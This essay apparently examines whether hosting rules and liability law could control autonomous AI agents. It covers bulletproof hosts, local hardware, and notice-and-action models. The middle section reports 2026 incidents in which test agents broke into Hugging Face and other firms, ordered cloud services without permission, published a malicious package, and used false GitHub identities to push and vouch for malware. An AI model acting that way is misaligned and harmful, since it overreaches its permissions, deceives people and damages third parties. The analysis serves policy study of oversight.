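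So-called bulletproof hosts go further and advertise that they ignore complaints about crime. Governments have recently tried to cut them off with sanctions, which freeze assets and bar people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with the target. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg that it accused of serving ransomware gangs and data thieves. According to the Treasury, Aeza's leaders responded by rebranding and moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The United States sanctioned Hypercore in November, along with firms in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it said had helped Aeza. On the same day the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg host.

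The European Union had a similar experience with Stark Industries, which it sanctioned in May 2025. The security company Recorded Future found that Stark had begun moving its network to other companies before the EU announced the sanctions. Sanctions evidently delayed these hosts and lost them money and suppliers, but in Aeza's case it took more than four months to extend them from the first company to its replacement, and an agent needs perhaps an hour to move.

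The moves also show that bulletproof hosts often depend on ordinary companies in other countries, which lease them addresses, network connections and machines. Governments could use this dependence. When the November sanctions were announced, American and allied cybersecurity agencies advised internet providers to learn more about the businesses that lease from them, which amounts to a reseller check. Police can act faster when the machines are within their reach. Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from one such host in November 2025, immediately taking thousands of virtual servers offline. An operator with a thousand agents there would have lost them all that day, but one with a single agent and a backup could have restarted it elsewhere that evening.

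## Can an agent run on a small local machine instead?

An operator who loses a rented server could restart the agent on a computer at home, where no hosting company can switch it off. But the operator would still need a model provider unless the model runs at home too.

### Only the loop at home

The agent loop needs very little hardware. rohitg00's guide to OpenClaw gives a minimum of 2 GB of memory, two processor cores and a stable internet connection, and lists the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, as suitable. It also includes two much smaller related programs. PicoClaw needs 10 MB of memory on a $10 board, and MimiClaw runs on a $5 chip.

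Rules for hosts don't apply to these devices, and no government could realistically control who buys a $10 board. But the model provider still receives every prompt and can still close the account. The operator may also be easier to trace, because the requests now come from a home internet address. An internet provider can usually match that address to a subscriber, unless the operator hides it with a VPN.

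### How much memory a model needs

Running the model at home takes a much bigger machine. As on a rented GPU, the model's parameters have to fit in memory:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits lowers quality somewhat but cuts the memory they need to a quarter. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs about 15 GB, and one with 1.05 trillion needs about 525 GB. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to ZimaSpace's *Open Models Are Catching Frontier AI*, would need 1,400 GB, more than twice the memory of a rented server with eight H100s.

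Real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests, because common 4-bit formats store some parameters at higher precision. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model that took 16.65 GB, compared with the 13.5 GB the formula gives. The study ran it on the processor of an ordinary desktop computer with 67 GB of memory, whose graphics card had far too little memory to hold the model.

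The agent's history also takes up memory. A model of this size might need 100 KB per token, so a history of 50,000 tokens would take 5 GB.

### How fast it runs

To produce a token, the machine has to read every parameter it uses from memory. When it serves one agent, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

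Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, reads about 270 GB a second from memory. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the machine must read 15 GB per token and can produce at most 270 ÷ 15 = 18 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If 3 billion of the 30 billion are active, the machine reads 1.5 GB per token and the limit rises to 180 tokens a second, although all 15 GB must still fit in memory.

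Actual speeds are lower. In October 2025 the research group LMSYS got about 50 tokens a second from a DGX Spark running gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model with 3.6 billion active parameters, compared with the formula's ceiling of about 150. On much cheaper hardware, hobbyists cited in *LLMersion* (2026) measured 4 to 9 tokens a second from a 3-billion-parameter model on an $80 board and 5 to 15 on entry-level laptops.

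Slow hardware matters less for an unattended agent than for a chatbot, because nobody is waiting for the answer. If an agent runs every half hour and writes 3,000 tokens each time, it needs less than three minutes at 18 tokens a second and ten minutes at 5.

### What the machines cost

The speeds in this table are ceilings for a dense 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, calculated from each machine's advertised bandwidth.

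| Machine | Memory | Price | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that needs a computer around it | 32 GB | Under $2,500 (2025) | 119 |
| GMKtec Evo-X2, a mini-PC with an AMD processor | 128 GB | $2,700 (February 2026) | 17 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | $4,699 (February 2026) | 18 |

Epoch AI lists the price of the gaming card, and *Nvidia GB10-powered DGX Spark with 128 GB LPDDR5X memory* (Saha, 2026) lists the price of the mini-PC. The mini-PC costs about as much as renting a 24 GB card for 14 months.

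These prices may already be out of date, because a shortage of memory chips has made computers more expensive. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributes a $700 increase in the price of the DGX Spark to the shortage. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Apple raised the price of one MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 without changing the machine. The chairman of SK Group, whose companies include a leading memory manufacturer, expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Tom's Hardware.

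A 1.05-trillion-parameter model would need at least five linked 128 GB mini-PCs, which would cost $13,500 in total. A wealthy hobbyist could afford that, but the links between the machines would slow the model down.

### How capable are the models that fit?

In data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 85% in August 2025. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the gap in practical use may be somewhat longer.

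Exam scores can also understate the gap between agents, because mistakes add up over many steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. At 99% per step, that drops to 37%. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the real difference is probably smaller. A Stanford study that DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses found that models with up to 20 billion active parameters compete with the best models on many tasks, but the same caution applies because it tested them on language model queries rather than multi-step agent tasks.

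Coding tests are more like an agent's work, and on one of them a small model scored surprisingly close to stronger models. In December 2025 the French company Mistral reported that Devstral Small 2, with 24 billion parameters, solved 68% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs. Mistral's larger open-weight model, with 123 billion parameters, solved 72%. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. Each company ran its own tests, and the problems are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

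Small models have improved since then. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* (2026) says Qwen3.8-27B ran reliably on consumer graphics cards in August, and argues that many routine agent tasks no longer need a closed model.

Local models probably lag further on harder work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model of any size, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity tasks, compared with an average of four months for general ability. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 gaming card will match the previous version, GLM-5.2, in roughly 18 months. If that is right, an operator who wants an agent for difficult break-ins would get a much better one by renting big GPUs or using stolen model access than by buying a gaming card.

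### What a local agent still depends on

A local agent still needs electricity and an internet connection. A desktop that draws 150 watts around the clock uses about 110 kWh a month, which costs roughly $19 at 17 cents per kWh. The internet provider can cut the connection, but this would also cut off everyone else in the house. The operator could also switch to a mobile connection.

Most useful tasks also require accounts with other services. An agent that sells things needs a marketplace account and a way to receive money, and one that sends email usually needs an email service, since many internet providers block mail sent directly from home connections. If an agent runs a fake shop, its operator will probably rent a server for the website. The host would see an ordinary website, while the agent would run on a computer in someone's home. A response duty could still get the shop taken down,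 but the agent would keep running and could open another.

Buying hardware is also much harder for an agent than renting it, because somebody has to accept the delivery and plug the machine in. Running locally is therefore mainly a way for human operators to avoid cloud providers. An agent with no principal would have to hire a helper or break into other people's computers. The owner of a hijacked computer could miss a small loop, but might well notice a 15 GB model that keeps the graphics card busy.

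### What a thousand agents would take

Local hardware becomes less practical when an operator wants to run many agents at once. Suppose a thousand agents use a dense 30-billion-parameter model on $2,700 mini-PCs. If every agent is always busy and has its own machine, the operator needs a thousand machines. If the agents are mostly idle and six take turns on each machine, 167 are enough.

One machine can also serve several agents at the same time. It reads the model's parameters once to produce every agent's next token, but it must also store and read each agent's history. If the model takes 15 GB and each history takes 5 GB, 22 agents use 125 GB, nearly all the machine's memory. The machine has to read all 125 GB for each round of tokens, so each agent gets only about two tokens a second.

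| Arrangement | Machines | Price | Power at 150 watts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One busy agent per machine | 1,000 | $2.7 million | 150 kW |
| Six agents take turns | 167 | About $451,000 | 25 kW |
| 22 busy agents share, at two tokens a second | 46 | About $124,000 | 7 kW |

Even the second arrangement would use about 18,000 kWh a month, roughly twenty times as much as an average American household. The operator could spread the machines over several buildings, but would then need people to look after them. Websites might also notice hundreds of agents sharing one home IP address. A data centre avoids most of these problems, and an H100 reads its memory about twelve times as fast as the mini-PC. With a 1.05-trillion-parameter model, each group of six agents taking turns would need at least five machines, so all thousand agents would need about 835.

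Large operators may have less of an advantage than these estimates suggest. A criminal group could afford $124,000, and a thousand slow agents writing scam emails all day could do plenty of damage.

### Is control through computing obsolete?

Ansari cites Lee Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make controlling AI through access to computing power partly obsolete, because people no longer depend on a few cloud companies to run them. Ansari adds that customer checks become ineffective when the model runs on the operator's own laptop. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, compares open-weight models to encryption, which anyone can copy, and contrasts both with centrifuges, which are physical machines that governments can inspect.

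*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated how much computing harmful campaigns would need, including disinformation, voice cloning and targeted scam emails. Puri based the size of each campaign on real cases and simulated the work with models below 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, could handle even the upper estimate for every campaign. A buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

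Stricter computing thresholds wouldn't solve this, because a threshold low enough to catch harmful campaigns would also catch ordinary work, which often needs more computing. Puri found that every lawful use he examined, including protein research and transcribing customer service calls, needed more computing than the harmful campaigns did.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models this small can carry out the campaigns. If they can't yet, he expects they soon will, because the model size needed to reach a middling score on one benchmark fell about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a 30-billion-parameter model would match today's 1.05-trillion-parameter models in about 18 months. But reaching a middling test score with smaller models is weak evidence that they will handle long agent tasks. His estimates also cover only the computing, and a disinformation campaign would still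 need thousands of social media accounts.

Critics of the obsolescence argument reply that efficiency also helps whoever has the most computing power. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and capable models, calls it misleading to conclude that computing power now matters less. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim makes the related point that models that spend longer working on each answer occupy GPUs for longer, and not everyone has enough GPUs.

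Both replies mainly concern competition between countries and companies, where the total amount of computing matters a great deal. They are much less convincing for a single agent. If a 30-billion-parameter model is good enough for the task, the agent can run on one desktop, and no duty on hosts can prevent that. The replies are stronger for large fleets of agents. They also hold for the newest capabilities, but perhaps only for a year or two, since Epoch AI expects that what the best models can do today will soon be available very cheaply.

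Gomes and Ansari would both move some control into the chips. Gomes proposes pilot programmes for chips that can prove facts about how people use them, starting with voluntary adoption in the next generation. Such chips might eventually give governments some influence over local setups. They would not affect the graphics cards and Mac minis that people already own, and high memory prices give owners a good reason to keep using them.

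## Would customer checks have stopped the agent incidents of 2026?

Several serious incidents in 2026 involved agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AISI were running unattended in research and tests. The agents ran on machines that these organisations or a partner had set up, rather than on home computers, where a host couldn't have reached them. They used strangers' accounts, broke into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people. The organisations later published reports detailed enough to work out roughly what each of the four duties would have changed.

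| Incident | Whose computers | Whose accounts | Who noticed | How long stopping took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay program on Hugging Face, May | OpenAI's, then Hugging Face's | Hugging Face users' | An OpenAI team saw agents getting online at about that time | Agents were still getting online in July |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's, plus an application on a third platform | Other people's, at several services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days from internet access to containment at OpenAI |
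| Break-ins at three organisations, from April | A test environment of Anthropic's partner Irregular | Partly the victims'; in one case, accounts the agent opened | Anthropic, in a later review | Roughly three months to discover the earliest |
| Attempted attack on an open-source project, July | AISI's | GitHub accounts the agent opened | AISI's security monitoring | Three days to notice, then an hour |

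### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It also runs small applications for its users, so in May it was a host as well as a target. OpenAI found that agents in a research run had obtained six Hugging Face login tokens that were exposed on the internet. One agent used a token to put a small relay program on Hugging Face's servers.

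That agent had in effect obtained hosting on somebody else's account. A stricter check at signup wouldn't have helped, because the account already existed. OpenAI has no evidence that the relay was connected to the break-in seven weeks later.

The July break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents looked for answers elsewhere. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. They ran in separate sandboxes (isolated environments) and shared an improvised message board.

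OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

- **27 June.** A monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run needn't stop.
- **5 July.** After the agents' traffic had knocked out an internal software server, OpenAI took the server offline. It resumed cyber tests two days later.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the public internet.
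- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and shut it down.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- **17 July.** OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data.
- **19 July.** OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm about its own research systems.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containment.

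Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is about the missed warnings. These warnings also matter for hosts, because in June and early July OpenAI knew more about the agents than any outside company could have learned from a customer form.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it didn't know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker or a model provider was running it. It reported the case to the police.

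Records at a fourth company, a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, helped explain the break-in. The agents had stored files there in a customer's account. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

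Making this connection took a week from the end of the break-in. If Organization 1 had been required to respond to a warning, that might have saved a few of those days, provided its logs showed who was using the account. The extra time would have been useful, because on 19 July agents in OpenAI's tests were still extending their access to OpenAI's own systems, partly with material left over from the earlier activity.

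The agents also created load balancers in OpenAI's public cloud environment that day. A load balancer distributes incoming internet traffic among machines, and cloud companies typically charge for it, so the agents had ordered a cloud service on their developer's account without permission. The request presumably looked to the cloud company like an ordinary one from a well-known customer. An identity check would have confirmed that the customer was OpenAI, and OpenAI could truthfully have declared that it ran unattended agents.

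### What the third platform could have known

The agents also used a computer hosted by Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, a customer's application there let anyone on the internet compile and run code without logging in. OpenAI identifies the application as part of CyberGym, another test of hacking skills. OpenAI's agents launched the break-in from the application and relayed their traffic through it.

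Modal says its platform and the barriers between its customers held. Its technology chief said in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the weakness was in the customer's code.

Modal would have learned almost nothing about the agents from knowing this customer better. The agents never applied for an account, so Modal had no application to refuse. If Modal had asked whether software on the customer's machine used a language model to choose its actions, the customer could truthfully have said no, because the models were running at OpenAI and the software only carried out the instructions they sent.

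Modal might have noticed the traffic, but it would have been hard to interpret. Some of the data the agents sought was in CyberGym files on Hugging Face, so a connection from a CyberGym application to Hugging Face wouldn't necessarily look strange. The agents also sent results through public text-sharing sites and temporary tunnels, which is more unusual, but an application that runs strangers' code probably produces some odd traffic in a normal week.

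Modal could more easily have known that the application was open to everyone. It says that running code without a login is never the default, so a customer has to choose it. A host could look for customers who do and require them to add a login or restrict outgoing connections, both of which Modal already recommends. Either measure would probably have helped more here than a passport check, although neither is one of the four duties.

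A response duty would have required Modal to act once Hugging Face had spotted the relay, for example by stopping the customer's container and saving its logs. The logs may have been especially valuable, since skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as saying it reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on a code sandbox.

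Stopping the container wouldn't have ended the break-in, though. On 12 July, an agent used the Modal application to download a private file from Hugging Face. Another agent fetched the same file that evening through OpenAI's own software server. Modal's customer records would also have pointed investigators to the application's owner, who was another victim. To trace the break-in to OpenAI, they would have needed records of who had connected to the application.

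The damage to Hugging Face's customers was fairly small. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently related to the hacking tests.

### The agent that couldn't buy a phone number

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

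One of these incidents provides the most direct evidence in any of the reports of how signup checks affect an agent. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to buy one, all of which failed. Eventually it found an email provider that let it sign up, and it used that address to open the PyPI account.

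Defeating a US phone check costs only cents, but this agent couldn't raise the money, which supports the idea that even a weak check can stop an agent that can't pay. The check only worked at the companies that used it, however. One lenient email provider undid its effect, and a person could also have done so by giving the agent a dollar.

Neither an email provider nor a software registry is a host, so a rule requiring only hosts to identify or refuse customers wouldn't have applied. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

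In the other two incidents, Claude directly attacked systems it could reach over the internet. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

The test machines' internet provider could in principle have noticed a scan of that size, much as Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected ROME. It could not have relied on complaints from victims, because Anthropic reached two of the three organisations and neither had detected anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, the day after it began reading its transcripts.

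### False identities at GitHub

AISI gave its agents internet access to see what they could do with it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that a member of the public had warned that the code was malware. The agent then used another of its accounts to vouch for the code.

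GitHub's rule that a human must create each account didn't keep the agent out. A duty to refuse such agents would have needed a check, such as requiring proof that a known person or organisation had authorised the account. AISI could have provided that proof for accounts it wanted, but it had no reason to do so for these. GitHub couldn't have distinguished an agent without proof from an ordinary person without it, so it would have had to require proof from everybody.

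The agent also left behind accounts with instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used these accounts. Because one signup served several agents, a check on each new account would have missed the later users.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its machines on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI owned the machines, so it could shut everything down at once without first working out who was responsible. GitHub could have suspended the accounts on its own when somebody called the code malware, and a duty to respond by a short deadline might have made that happen sooner.

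### The duties against the incidents

The table assumes that the duties apply to companies that rent out or run computing, except where it mentions an extension to other services.

| Incident | Identification | Declaration | Refusal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay program, May | No effect | No effect | No effect | Could have shortened it, if somebody reported the program |
| Hugging Face, July | No effect | No effect | No effect | Could have shortened it slightly and helped trace it |
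| Three organisations | Might have prevented the PyPI attack, if extended to email and PyPI | Could have helped trace it | Might have prevented the PyPI attack, with the same extension | Little effect, because the victims reached hadn't noticed |
| Open-source project | Might have prevented it, if extended to GitHub | Could have helped trace it | Might have prevented it, if GitHub demanded proof from everyone | Could have shortened it |

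The response duty works best, but only if someone notices the incident and knows whom to tell. Hugging Face could have told Modal about the relay, but the companies that Claude broke into had nothing to report.

The declaration duty would have helped somewhat with tracing, because Irregular and AISI would presumably have answered truthfully. A host that received a complaint about one of their machines could then have seen that the machine ran agents and called the right person. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's cloud company would have held the declaration, and Hugging Face couldn't have seen it. If victims could look up which organisation ran agents from a given address, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI before OpenAI called to ask about its own data.

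### Anonymous operators and agents that rent servers

Identity checks may still be useful, despite the many entries of "no effect". The agents in these incidents had known owners, who kept transcripts, shut down their tests and published what they found. An anonymous criminal would do none of this, and a payment record at a host might be the only lead. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 is closer to the customers these checks are meant for, though it might well have used a false name.

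The tests also made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safeguards that normally apply to customers. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But an operator who runs an open-weight model can leave such safeguards out.

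In the testers' accounts of the four incidents, no agent rented a server in its own name. The nearest equivalents are the relay program on a stranger's Hugging Face account and the load balancers on OpenAI's account. Outside these incidents, AkashGuard rented machines by itself, but used a person's account and money.

So we can't tell from these incidents how a host's checks would perform against a self-sovereign agent, or against any agent that applies for a server with no principal behind it. Such an agent might also go unnoticed for a long time. Claude broke into companies that didn't notice for weeks or months, and an agent that paid $12 a month for its server and attacked nobody would give people even less reason to look.

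## Which liability rules for other intermediaries could serve as a model?

A response duty would have helped most in the incidents of 2026, and lawmakers could base one on existing rules for other intermediaries. Companies that store files, carry phone calls or hold money also can't fully see what their customers do, and the law already sets out their obligations when a customer causes harm. EU law and US copyright law protect a company from liability until someone tells it about a problem, and continue to protect it if it then acts. US law on online speech protects companies with almost no conditions. Banks must identify customers and report suspicious ones, and telephone companies must know whose calls they accept and help trace illegal calls.

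These rules would treat the same complaint very differently. Suppose a ticket shop emails a host on Monday at 9 a.m. Since 2 a.m., a server at one of the host's internet addresses has tried 40,000 passwords on the shop's login page. The shop suspects an AI agent, because someone using the same server has also sent its help desk fluent emails asking for password resets. The host looks up the address and finds a $12 server, a customer's name and a card. There are at least three possible explanations:

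- The customer's agent is attacking the shop, with or without the customer's knowledge.
- A thief has taken over an honest customer's server.
- The customer is a security firm, and the shop's head office hired it to test the login page.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. The Council of the European Union's text names cloud computing and web hosting as examples of hosting services.

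Article 6 protects a host from liability for what its customers store, provided the host doesn't know of the illegal activity or content and, once it does know, acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection if it knew facts that made the illegality apparent. A general awareness that some customers break the law doesn't count as knowledge. A host that loses the protection isn't automatically liable, because national law decides liability.

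A host usually gains knowledge of illegal content from a notice, and Article 16 requires every host to provide an easy electronic way to submit one. A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". A host that ignores its duties under the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A law that made hosts scan every server for misbehaving agents would probably conflict with it. A declaration duty might not, since asking customers whether they run unattended agents is neither monitoring nor looking for illegal activity. Article 7 lets a host investigate voluntarily and in good faith without losing its liability protection.

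On the first day, the host in the example would have to confirm that it had received the shop's notice and decide whether the notice showed something clearly illegal. Forty thousand password attempts nearly meet that standard, although the security firm's test would look the same. If the host suspended the server, it would have to tell the customer why by the time the suspension began, and say whether software had made the decision.

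If the host waited, the shop could sue for the later damage under national law, and Article 6 might no longer protect the host. If the host suspended an innocent customer, the customer could claim breach of contract. The act requires online platforms to run an internal appeals process, but an ordinary cloud host doesn't normally count as one, so the customer would have to rely on the contract and the courts.

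The act also fits agents imperfectly because it was designed for stored information. An agent's attack can work without anyone visiting the server it runs on, so disabling public access to the server's files would not stop it. The host has to stop the program or block its outgoing traffic. A court might still apply Article 6, which mentions illegal activity as well as content, but a law about agents should explicitly require hosts to stop the conduct.

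### Section 512 of the US copyright act

The American version of notice and action covers only copyright. GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* contains its text, section 512, which Congress passed in 1998. A host can't be made to pay damages for infringing material that a customer stores if it meets these conditions:

- It doesn't know about the infringement, or acts quickly once it does.
- It doesn't profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
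- It names an agent (here a contact person) to receive notices, and quickly removes the material when a proper notice arrives.
- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tells customers about it and reasonably carries it out.

A host that fails to meet the conditions of the copyright safe harbour loses that defence and has to fight the claim on its merits, with damages of up to $150,000 per work if it infringed wilfully. The law imposes no fine for the failure itself.

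Section 512 handles mistakes in more detail than the European act. A host that removes material in good faith isn't liable to the customer, provided it follows a set procedure:

1. The host promptly tells the customer about the removal.
2. The customer can send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. It must include a name, an address and a telephone number, and accept the authority of a US federal court.
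3. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant.
4. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant has gone to court.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice must pay for the resulting damage.

If Congress extended this procedure to attacks, the host in the example would disable the server on day one and write to the customer. It would lose the defence if it waited, and it would not be liable for a mistaken suspension made in good faith. An honest customer could get the server restored, but two weeks offline could ruin a small business.

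The counter-notice would also partly serve the purpose of a refusal duty. An agent with no principal could open an account, but once somebody complained, it couldn't truthfully name a person who accepts a court's authority. ITWeb objects that existing law always depends on finding whoever deployed an agent, and a self-funding agent may have no such person. A counter-notice avoids this problem because the server stays off until someone comes forward, so the host doesn't have to find the deployer.

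### Cox v. Sony

Section 512 gives companies a reason to act only if they would otherwise face a serious risk of losing in court. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) has removed much of that risk.

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices of infringement. Cox warned subscribers, then suspended them, and could close an account after 13 notices. It closed 32 accounts for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

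On 25 March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended customers to use the service for infringement. Copyright owners can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough.

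Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would not have ruled out liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from very specific knowledge. Cox lacked such specific knowledge because each notice identified a connection, which a whole household or coffee shop might share. She thought the problem was worse when Cox supplied a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers of its own.

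A host often knows more than Cox did, because a $12 server normally has one customer and a good notice identifies one account. But if the customer is a reseller, the host is in much the same position as Cox was with the smaller providers. Or a thief may be using the server, as in the second explanation of the attack on the ticket shop.

The decision is about copyright, so it doesn't settle what a hacking victim could claim, but Sotomayor's opinion discusses two recent cases outside copyright in which the Court was also reluctant to hold companies liable for other people's wrongdoing. Social media companies weren't liable for a terrorist attack merely because they had failed to remove the group's accounts, and gun makers weren't liable merely because they knew in general that some dealers supplied Mexican cartels. A host that rents servers to the public and is slow to act on complaints would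 probably have a good defence. A bulletproof host that advertises that it ignores complaints would face a greater risk of liability, since advertising can be evidence of intent.

Lawyers disagree about whether this is an improvement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, in which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, call the Court's direction a welcome corrective.

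Sotomayor writes that internet providers now have no reason to qualify for section 512's protection, and Cox's lawyer conceded in court that the section wouldn't do anything in future. The majority replied that section 512 only creates defences and never made anyone liable. A safe harbour for hosts that act on notices about agents would therefore protect them from a liability that may barely exist. To make reluctant hosts act, Congress would have to write the duty into the law, with a penalty for breach.

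### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives the broadest protection. Under the official text at GovInfo, no provider of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A host keeps this protection even after receiving a notice, and the section gives it no duty to act. The section doesn't shield hosts from federal criminal law or copyright claims.

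A second part, in *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996), protects a provider that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable. Congress meant this to let companies moderate without becoming responsible for whatever they missed.

It is unclear whether section 230 would protect a host from a lawsuit over a customer's agent. If the agent published lies about the ticket shop on a website, the host would very probably be safe. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the section protected the web host GoDaddy from a defamation claim over newsletters on a customer's site. Password guessing is harder to describe as publishing. In 2021 another appeals court let parents sue the company behind Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the product's design. The shop could similarly argue that it was suing the host for keeping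 a machine running, regardless of what information passed through it.

A second difficulty is that the information must come from another "information content provider", which the law defines as a person or entity responsible for creating it. For most agents, a court would presumably treat the operator as that provider, but if an agent has no known principal, a victim could argue that no such provider exists. The protection is also weaker for a managed agent service, since a host that runs the agent loop and supplies the model may have helped to create what the agent wrote.

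Under this template, the host in the example could choose to do nothing on day one. It would face little legal risk for waiting, especially after *Cox*, unless it was knowingly helping a criminal. Suspending a customer by mistake would also carry little risk, because most hosting contracts allow suspension for abuse. The result would therefore depend entirely on the host's goodwill, which may be enough at a large company with an abuse team and a reputation to protect, but not at the hosts that cause the most trouble.

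### The bank model

The US Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require much more, and they apply before anyone complains. When a person opens an account, the bank must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity within a reasonable time. It must also understand what the customer will use the account for, so that it can recognise unusual activity.

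A bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and must also telephone the authorities if the matter is urgent. It may not tell the customer about the report, and federal law protects it from lawsuits over what it reports. Neglecting these duties can lead to large penalties. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

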